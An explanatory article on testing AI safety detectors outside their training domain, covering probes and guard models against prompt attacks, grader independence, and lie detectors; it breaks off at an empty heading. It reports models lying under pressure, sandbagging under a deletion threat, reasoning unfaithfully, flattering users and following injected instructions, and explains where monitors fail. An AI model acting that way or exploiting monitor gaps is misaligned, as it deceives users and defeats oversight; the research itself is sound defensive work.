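# Testing safety detectors outside their training domain, and why their graders should be independent

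## What is being tested, and who decides the right answer

A safety detector is a program that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that look unsafe, such as a lie, an invented fact, a request for help with a weapon or a command that would wipe a customer's files. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), detectors are now standard around the most capable of these models. Before relying on a detector, people need to know how often it is right. Measuring this requires a set of examples and the correct answer for each, and a flaw in either can make a poor detector look good.

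An imaginary airline has a chat assistant, a language model that answers customers and can change their bookings. Sometimes the assistant reports that it has cancelled a flight when the cancellation failed. A detector reads each reply and flags those that look like false reports. A grader then decides whether each reply really contains a false report, and the airline compares the detector's flags with the grader's labels. The grader may be a clerk with access to the bookings, a program that searches them, or another language model, which researchers usually call a judge. The system being evaluated includes both the detector and the assistant.

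The grader must also label the replies that the detector did not flag. If the clerk checks only flagged replies, nobody finds the false reports that the detector missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes this fault in medicine. When doctors order the definitive test only for patients with a positive scan, the scan appears to miss fewer cases than it does.

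The airline can answer its question from the bookings, but the bookings don't show whether the assistant meant to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, because the label is a claim about a model's beliefs and goals. They discuss a model that developers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model may only be carrying out a trained response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything, and a grader cannot tell the difference from the transcript.

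### Three kinds of detector

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the final-layer activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe requires very little extra computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

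A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model it monitors, but it does require running a second model on every conversation. What it treats as unsafe depends on its training labels, which also come from a grader. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had one language model write replies at chosen levels of harmful intent and a judge model score the harm in each. They used the judge's scores to divide the training set into safe and unsafe.

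A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, for instance to read a conversation and rate from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant is to have lied. It needs no further training, and its operator can change it by rewriting the instructions. Their wording matters, and Fomin ran one such monitor with four prompts to see how its accuracy varied. It is still unclear which kind of detector works best. *Telling FIBS* (2026), an experimental paper on probes for sabotage and deception, describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text-reading monitors as mixed.

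### From a score to an alarm

Suppose the airline's detector has scored ten replies and the clerk has checked each against the bookings.

| Reply | Detector's score | Clerk's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | honest |
| 2 | 0.91 | false report |
| 3 | 0.88 | false report |
| 4 | 0.80 | false report |
| 5 | 0.62 | honest |
| 6 | 0.55 | false report |
| 7 | 0.40 | honest |
| 8 | 0.31 | honest |
| 9 | 0.22 | honest |
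| 10 | 0.08 | honest |

The detector flags any reply that scores at or above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, it flags replies 1 to 4. Recall, the share of bad cases that it flags, is then 75% (three out of four). The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 17% (one out of six). Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 33%.

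AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking alone. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a bad case and a harmless one, and the false report has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless cases higher than bad ones.

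That formula contains no threshold, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An airline that tolerates no false alarms would have to set its threshold above 0.97, because of reply 1, and would then catch nothing. Gao found something close to this in a real test, where a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in material the agent read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases and classes the test as too small.) The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per reply or per conversation. By Gao's arithmetic, 5% per reply becomes 40% per ten-reply conversation if the errors are independent.

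Recall and the false-positive rate also do not determine what share of alarms are correct. In the table, three of the four alarms at 0.70 are correct. But if only four replies in a thousand are false reports, the same detector flags three of those four and 166 of the 996 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

### The domain of the claim, and the domain of the test

No detector works everywhere, so anyone who claims that one works should specify in advance the range of inputs and conditions the claim covers. This range is the admissible domain. For the airline, it might be English-language chats about bookings, up to fifty messages long, with the current version of the assistant.

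The term "training domain" is not standard. Automated driving has an established term for a similar idea, "operational design domain", which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as the "operating conditions under which a given [automated driving system] is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on geography and time of day. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general, because a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks without such limits. The limits are harder to define for language than for driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers often use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification.

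An input can lie inside the admissible domain and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes "in-domain" inputs from "in-distribution" ones. The usual test of a classifier covers only in-distribution inputs. Developers set aside a random sample of their examples, train the detector on the rest and score it on the sample. The examples in this held-out test set are new to the detector, but they come from the same sources as the training data. A held-out domain is a whole source, topic, behaviour or setting from which the developers used no examples to train the detector, tune it or choose its threshold. Scores on the two can differ widely. Fomin found that one probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out test sets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training.

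One reason for such a drop is that the detector has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the property to be detected. If all the harmless examples are office e-mails, a probe can score well by recognising the layout of an e-mail. A held-out test set contains the same kind of e-mails, so the shortcut works there too.

Testers can hold out a domain only if they know what the training data contained, and outsiders seldom know this for commercial guard models. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They had a judge model search a sample of the training data for the excluded behaviours, and it usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, mostly by mistake. With the threshold set for a low false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations, the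 guard models caught on average 39% of failures of the excluded kinds.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on. The airline could face at least eight such shifts.

| What changes | In the training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | cancelled flights | lost luggage |
| Source | chats with test staff | chats with real customers |
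| Style | full sentences | abbreviations and typing errors |
| Length | five messages | two hundred messages |
| Language | English | Swahili |
| Model producing the text | last year's assistant | its successor |
| Kind of misbehaviour | reporting a failed action as done | hiding an action that the customer never requested |
| How common it is | every second reply | four replies in a thousand |

Several of these changes have measurably worsened detection. Kramár and colleagues say that moving from short to long inputs is especially hard for existing probes. A change in the model is easy to overlook because the task and the customers stay the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained four models further with rewards for correct results. Outside the probes' domain, the average AUROC fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, although the models were never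 trained to evade the probes. The same concern applies to text that the monitored model did not write. Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model produced it and off-policy if someone else wrote or scripted it. A detector that does well on scripted lies may still miss spontaneous ones.

Feng and colleagues separately test two ways in which misbehaviour can be new. In four of their seven test sets, the prompts are unfamiliar, as with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules). In the other three, the prompts are ordinary but the replies are strange, for example extreme flattery or an attempt to control the user. The researchers also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to see how often unfamiliarity alone sets off an alarm. This matters because their remedy, an added detector that flags whatever looks unlike the training data, can raise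 false alarms on anything new. Adding it raised average recall only from 39% to 45%.

### Four conditions for an independent grader

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that the grader's labels are correct. How much we can trust those labels depends partly on how independent the grader is, and independence consists of four conditions.

The grader should not be the system being evaluated. Medical researchers call a violation of this rule incorporation bias. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray predicts surgery. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray influences the outcome it is supposed to predict, and its measured accuracy comes out too high.

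Independence of descent means that the grader does not derive from the evaluated system or from the same parent model. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that a judge that shares a vendor's later training also shares its blind spots, though the paper promotes a rival judge. A related judge may also show self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

Blindness means that the grader does not see the detector's verdict. Suppose the clerk notices the score of 0.97 on reply 1, reads the reply again with suspicion, and relabels it a false report. The AUROC in the table rises from 0.79 to 0.96, even though the detector has not changed. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a person who had not seen the monitor's prediction labelled the responses, which guards against this problem. That person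 belonged to the research team, so blindness does not require an outsider. The same paper also used a jury of three GPT models from OpenAI, and blinding does not remove their common origin.

An independent grader does not make mistakes on the same cases as the detector. When both make the same mistake, the detector's wrong flag matches the grader's wrong label and is counted as a success.

If the airline's detector is a prompted monitor that reads only the reply, the conditions come apart like this:

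| Grader | Different system | Separate descent | Blind to verdict | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector, run again without its first verdict | no | no | yes | no |
| A retrained copy of the detector, with the verdict | yes | no | no | no |
| An unrelated model that trusts the verdict | yes | yes | no | no |
| A clerk who reads only the reply and falls for the same confident wording | yes | yes | yes | no |
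| The detector's own model, with its verdict and the bookings | no | no | no | yes, if it goes by the bookings |
| A clerk with the bookings, without the verdict | yes | yes | yes | yes, as far as the bookings are right |

Descent is the only condition that cannot hold alone, because an unrelated grader is also a different system and so meets the identity condition too. The airline can check identity, descent and blindness from how it arranged the test, but to check for separate errors it has to compare the grader with better evidence on a sample of replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for including ordinary unflagged work in such a sample and restarting the check whenever the domain changes.

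A grader can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, and its mistakes can make a good detector look bad even when they are independent of the detector's. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI evaluation that ranks assessors by how separate they are from the team that built the system, treats independence as a qualification of evidence, not proof of correctness. Pavlou and colleagues describe a case in which researchers scored chest scans for COVID-19 against a single laboratory test that can miss early infections. The scans' measured specificity, the share of uninfected patients they cleared, was 25%. This may be too low, because some apparent false alarms may have been real infections.

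The airline's detector could therefore earn a high score for two unrelated reasons that don't show it works well. If the test replies resemble the training data, the score may be accurate for those replies and still be no evidence of how the detector would handle lost luggage or next year's assistant, even with the bookings as the answer key. If the labels come from a model related to the detector, the score may be wrong even for the replies in the test, however unfamiliar they are. Collecting chats from a new domain doesn't make the labels more reliable, and using a better grader doesn't make the chats less familiar.

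## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets left out of training

A prompt-attack classifier examines the text going into a language model and flags malicious prompts. These can be plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions an attacker has planted in material the model reads (prompt injection), or attempts to extract hidden text such as a password. Developers therefore pool several public datasets of attacks and add ordinary e-mails and questions as harmless examples. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, to find out how much a probe's score depends on training on other prompts from the same dataset.

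### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The usual way to score such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. As with a held-out test set, the probe never meets an unfamiliar source. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the prompts by source instead. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt and a goal, which left 17, and followed three steps for each dataset Dᵢ:

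1. Put all of Dᵢ aside.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16 datasets.
3. Run that probe on Dᵢ and compare the results with the labels.

In symbols:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without Dᵢ, and the metric may be accuracy (the share of prompts classified correctly) or another measure. Fomin also pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and computed a single AUROC from them. The study covered four models:

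| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC, though the rounded scores for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. Someone choosing among these probes by cross-validation would have seen almost no difference between them.

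Each model's single figure also hides how much the results vary between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe correctly classified the following shares of prompts in datasets it had not trained on.

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | injections in the output of software tools | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
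| LLMail | injections in e-mails | 100% | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 96.7% |
| Jayavibhav | attacks and harmless prompts | 50% | 69.1% |
| BIPIA | mostly injections in e-mails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% |
| Enron | office e-mails | 0% | 82.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe detected nine in ten of the requests in one and fewer than half in the other. Success on a dataset doesn't carry over between models either. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent prompts.

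The Enron row shows that a detector can raise many false alarms on harmless text from a source left out of training. A probe trained on Enron e-mails correctly passed 99.2% of new ones, but without Enron in training, it flagged about one in six. Many tests would miss this problem because they leave out only attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), for instance, left out each of four attack families in turn and found that its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so the test can't show whether the detector recognizes attacks or flags anything unlike that pool.

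Even a left-out dataset can contain duplicates or near-duplicates of prompts in the training data. Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets (10.5%), all harmless prompts, and expects that removing them would widen the gap. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial-style detector on 16 public benchmarks, keeps near-duplicates together in one fold and uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, but only as secondary checks. Its headline result comes from ordinary cross-validation.

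Even without copies of a left-out dataset, the training data can include other datasets of the same kind. With AdvBench left out, for example, the probe could still learn about harmful requests from HarmBench. Fomin therefore also ran a leave-one-category-out test, which removes all datasets of one kind together. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on jailbreaks and injections fell by only about a point, perhaps because datasets of the same kind had helped each other little before. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also removed.

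A developer who wants to claim that a detector can handle known kinds of attack from new sources needs to test it on datasets left out of training. To claim that it can handle new kinds of attack, the developer needs to leave whole attack categories out of training and test on those.

### What the probes may have recognised

Shortcuts could explain the drop, because this benchmark makes them easy to learn. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest would be right about 14% of the time.

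So the information is available to a probe, but that doesn't show that a probe uses it. To look more closely, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The one for Llama-3.1-8B produces 131,072 numbers, called features, of which about 47 are active at a given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as role-play or garbled text. A linear classifier trained on these features gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ, and Fomin's retention score measures how well that coefficient survives the loss of a dataset:

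rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the coefficient after training without Dᵢ. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 10 in the full classifier. When one dataset is left out at a time, the coefficient stays between 9 and 11 in most cases but drops to 0.3 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention is 0.03, because the formula takes the worst case.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives seven shortcuts and 0.7 gives 28. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a researcher who checked only this difference would have taken them for good signs of an attack.

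A feature that correctly identifies a kind of attack can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains that kind of attack, the feature will lose its coefficient when that dataset is left out of training, so the retention score can't be used to tell it apart from a feature that identifies the dataset's formatting.

Fomin then deleted the 14 shortcut features and retested the classifier. Average AUROC on the left-out datasets containing both kinds of prompt barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, though it should have improved if those features had caused the gap. Other features apparently made up for the missing ones, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

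In another experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best predict which dataset a prompt came from, removed them, and retrained the probe. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 on average. On individual datasets, performance rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the signals for dataset and for malice partly overlap, which would explain why removing one damages the other. But some overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark, because a classifier that can tell AdvBench from Enron has to separate harmful requests from office e-mails, and a detector that responded only to malice would do the same.

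Fomin tried seven standard fixes, but none closed the gap. They included removing the 16 directions, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the network to hide which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Training the network to hide the source dataset gained 0.4 points overall, but it raised the result on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on the password dataset by 9. Fomin found no settings for this method that were both better and stable.

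Some of the gap may arise because datasets define "malicious" differently. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of monitoring systems, labels prompts by intent rather than form, so a harmless request counts as harmless even inside a jailbreak template. A dataset built to collect jailbreak templates might label the same prompt malicious. If a probe is trained under one rule and tested on a left-out dataset that uses the other, its accuracy drops even when it applies the first rule correctly. Researchers could measure this effect by having one grader relabel a sample from every dataset under a single definition.

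### Test sets with only one kind of prompt

The 11 single-class datasets also make the results harder to interpret. On a dataset that contains only attacks, accuracy equals recall, so a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Deepset v2, one of the commercial-style detectors Fomin ran for comparison, comes close to flagging everything. It caught 99.8% of the harmful requests and would look excellent on AdvBench alone, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Another probe caught none of the InjecAgent prompts. Without harmless examples in the same format, nobody can tell whether it ranked those prompts badly or scored them just under the threshold.

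AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it requires both malicious and harmless prompts, so it can't be calculated for a dataset that has only one kind. The pooled AUROC includes these datasets by comparing every malicious prompt in the benchmark with every harmless one. By the class sizes that Fomin lists, the benchmark has about 49,000 malicious and 56,000 harmless prompts, which make about 2.7 billion pairs. Only about 56 million of these pairs, or 2%, consist of two prompts from the same dataset. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 therefore almost entirely measures how well the probes rank attacks from one dataset above harmless prompts from another.

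Pooling scores across datasets can distort the AUROC in either direction. An attack written for a password game is easy to tell from an Enron e-mail for reasons unrelated to malice, which raises the AUROC. But the two prompts are scored by different probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. If one probe generally gives lower scores than the other, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own prompts perfectly.

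Scoring each of the six mixed datasets separately avoids both problems. The AUROC on left-out data ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, a spread that isn't visible in the pooled figure. Fomin found that accuracy was still lower than in cross-validation, by an average of 12.5 points across the five datasets other than BIPIA. This is good evidence that single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap. The average loss with BIPIA included is given as 41.1 points, but that figure cannot come from the same probe, because it is larger than the probe's loss on any of the six datasets. The probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so it lost at most 37 points there, and it lost no more than 22.2 on any of the others.

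A better test set has attacks and harmless prompts that are similar in everything but intent. JailbreakBench, for example, contains harmful and harmless requests on similar themes. Where no such set exists, researchers can assemble one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combined injections from one dataset with harmless prompts, deliberately worded like attacks, from another. A detector that relies on suspicious vocabulary would raise false alarms on these prompts, though a detector might still tell the two halves apart by style because they come from different sources. The paper also tested detectors on a larger, balanced set without these lookalikes. The difference between the two results shows how much a detector's performance depends on easy harmless examples.

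### Choosing a layer with the test data

A researcher building a probe has to choose which layer and token to take the activations from. Fitting a logistic regression doesn't determine these, so the researcher tries several options and keeps the best one. The data used for that comparison effectively become part of the training process.

Fomin's comparison of models used the left-out datasets to choose the probes as well as to test them. For every model except Llama, the probe uses the layer and token with the best accuracy on those datasets. Llama's probe uses the final layer, although layer 27 did slightly better. The choice of layer can change accuracy substantially. On Llama, accuracy on left-out datasets was 71.6% at layer 19 and 82.3% at layer 27, and accuracy on BIPIA was 7.4% at layer 19 and 63.1% at the final layer. Choosing the best option raises the score on left-out data, so it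 probably makes the gap between cross-validation and left-out accuracy look smaller than it is. This doesn't weaken the case against cross-validation, but it makes the differences between models less reliable.

Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem years earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods for training classifiers that should work on unseen kinds of image, such as cartoons after training on photographs. They found that published studies often left out how the authors had chosen their settings, which made it possible that some had used the test data. They compared three ways of choosing:

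- by accuracy on a random sample set aside from the training domains;
- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the accuracy on them;
- by accuracy on a sample from the test domain itself, which they called an oracle and did not accept as a valid way to benchmark.

On a set of coloured digits, one method was 51.8% accurate when its settings were chosen on the training domains and 70.2% accurate when they were chosen on the test domain. A reader who didn't know how the settings were chosen would credit the method with 18 points that came from the test data. Averaged over all seven image collections, choosing settings on the test domain raised the accuracy of plain training, with no special method, by only about 2 points. When settings were chosen without the test domain, none of the eight special methods beat plain training by more than about a point on average.

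The same procedure can be used for prompt-attack probes. To test on Enron, a researcher would set Enron aside, then leave out each of the remaining 16 datasets in turn and train a probe on the other 15 for every candidate layer. The researcher would choose the layer with the best average over those 16 inner tests, train a probe with that layer on all 16 datasets, and run it once on Enron, which would have had no influence on the choice. With the seven combinations of layer and token that Fomin tried on Llama, the whole benchmark would require 952 inner probes, since a probe trained without Enron and Dolly can be used in the tests of both. Fomin needed only minutes to train each probe.

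This procedure keeps the test valid, but it doesn't always find the best settings. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, plain training averaged 63.8% when they chose settings by leaving out training domains, and 67.0% when they used a random sample. Most of the difference came from the coloured digits, where the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. Leaving out domains relies on the assumption that the unseen domain will differ from the training domains roughly as they differ from each other, which no one can check in advance.

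Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used the random-sample approach for a probe that they tested on 12 families of jailbreak. They chose its layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training prompts alone, so the test attacks did not influence the choice. However, this method favours the layer that does best on familiar data. They also found that changing the training prompts can improve detection of one family while worsening it for others, much as results on LLMail improved when Fomin removed related datasets. The layer with the best average score may still be a poor choice for a particular kind of attack.

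Researchers who never select settings on the test domain may still know from earlier work which ones do well there, and limit their search accordingly. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing one trained model on several domains, because settings that suit one domain are less likely to suit all. In one of the paper's image experiments, choosing settings on the test data gained 1.26 points when each test domain had its own settings and 0.72 when three domains shared the same settings. Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses a separate probe for each dataset, so it lacks this protection unless the researcher uses the same layer for all of them.

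### Probes trained on a single pair of datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger drops than Fomin did. The researchers trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful ones, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was over 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. They then tested the probes on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench and reported drops of 15 to 99 points.

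Each of the three outside test sets contains only harmless or only harmful prompts, and accuracy fell much less on the harmless set, Dolly, than on the two harmful ones. Accuracy on Dolly is the share of prompts that a probe correctly leaves unflagged. It fell by as little as 4.2 points, and ten of the 14 probes lost less than the stated minimum drop of 15 points. On the two harmful datasets, accuracy fell by between 56 and 99 points. The probes labelled most new prompts harmless, which is correct for Dolly but wrong for the other two datasets.

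A misplaced threshold could produce that pattern even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for these tests, but their figures allow a partial check. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. One on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold might help somewhat, but a probe with that result also has a ranking problem.

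Training on more datasets appears to help, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of classifier. Both used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on, while Fomin's classifier, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 8% or 29%, and Fomin's classifier caught 43%. Some of Fomin's advantage came from training on one of these two datasets when testing on the other. When both were left out of training, Fomin's result for the two together fell to 44.6%.

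Wang and colleagues make a stronger case than Fomin that detectors rely on shortcuts, because they changed the prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the results. When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts, most of the false alarms disappeared, and on Llama the probes then classified at least 96% correctly. The wording of a request therefore strongly affects the verdict even when the request is harmless. The substitutions sometimes produce odd sentences, which may account for some of the false alarms, but this oddity is hard to separate from the pattern that the experiment tests.

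Their other evidence is weaker. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets, close to the probes' accuracy. This shows that those datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, but not that the probes separate them that way.

They also asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes don't use that ability. This holds for plain requests, but Fomin got more mixed results on a wider range of attacks, using Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted monitor. It caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of injections hidden in other material. Rewriting the monitor's instructions raised its recall on injections to up to 93%, but it then also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

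### Public prompts and newly written ones

Researchers who cannot leave a dataset out of a guard model's training can write new prompts instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, had an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

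The two sets differ in more than their age. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 harmful and only ten harmless. A guard model that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so it loses accuracy when they become scarcer, even if it handles each kind exactly as before. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Harmful prompts make up 61.5% of the public set and 93.1% of the new one, so a model with the same recall on both would lose

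0.316 × (share of harmless prompts passed − recall).

Applying this to the overall rates that Young reports for five of the models gives the last column:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
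| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were much worse at catching the new prompts, and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains very little of their drop in performance. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed most harmful prompts in both sets, but the public set's 500 harmless prompts made this harder to see, so the mix explains nearly all of its drop.

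Young recommends judging guard models by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first on that basis. But a model that flagged every prompt would score 93% on the new set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the smallest drops, also had the lowest accuracy on harmless prompts, at about 65%. Their small drops may partly reflect a tendency to flag prompts whether or not they are harmful. The new set has too few harmless prompts to tell, since there are only ten and each one wrongly flagged raises the false-positive rate by ten percentage points.

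The reason the new prompts were so hard is also unclear. The guard models may have trained on the public prompts, which would make their public scores too high. But Young wrote the new prompts in a different style, presenting many requests as ordinary professional work, and chose styles that seemed likely to succeed. These prompts might have been just as hard for a model that had never seen a public benchmark. Young acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish between memorisation, a change in style and a real limit in ability.

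A third set of prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. It would contain newly written harmful requests that are as blunt as the public ones, and equally plain harmless requests in the same proportion as in the public set. If a guard model did much worse on this set than on the public prompts, it would probably have memorised some of the public prompts or learned to recognise their sources. If it did equally well on both and failed only on the professional-sounding requests, the style of those requests would be the problem.

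## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie left out of training

A grader can usually tell from a prompt's wording whether it asks for something harmful. Lies are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and a wrong answer from a language model may be an honest mistake. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, when they trained lie detectors on half the kinds of lie they had collected and tested them on the other half. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026.

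### Getting models to lie

One possible reason for the failure of earlier lie detectors was that they had learned from off-policy lies. Hopkins and colleagues therefore had open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produce lies of their own. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model a question in a neutral setting and record the answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for instance from a threat or an assigned role.
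3. Compare the two answers. If they conflict, the second is a candidate lie.
4. Ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model stands by its answer.

A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, then read the candidates together with the correct answers and removed doubtful cases. The researchers used 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. These are the main kinds of lie:

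| Kind of lie | Pressure | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The model speaks for a family whose son went to prison | It denies the conviction |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | A prompt threatens a chess program with deletion if its rating gets too high | It picks the wrong move and defends it |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Earlier examples put a star on the right answer, and now the star is on a wrong one | It picks the starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star |
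| Role-play | A drug company's press officer has orders to talk about packaging, not contamination | It says that faulty packaging caused a recall |
| Sycophancy | The user states a wrong opinion | It drops its own answer and agrees |
| Self-sycophancy | A user's message appears as the model's own earlier output | It judges the message differently |

The factual and role-play cases come from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether a model's statements match its beliefs, separately from whether those beliefs are correct.

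### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

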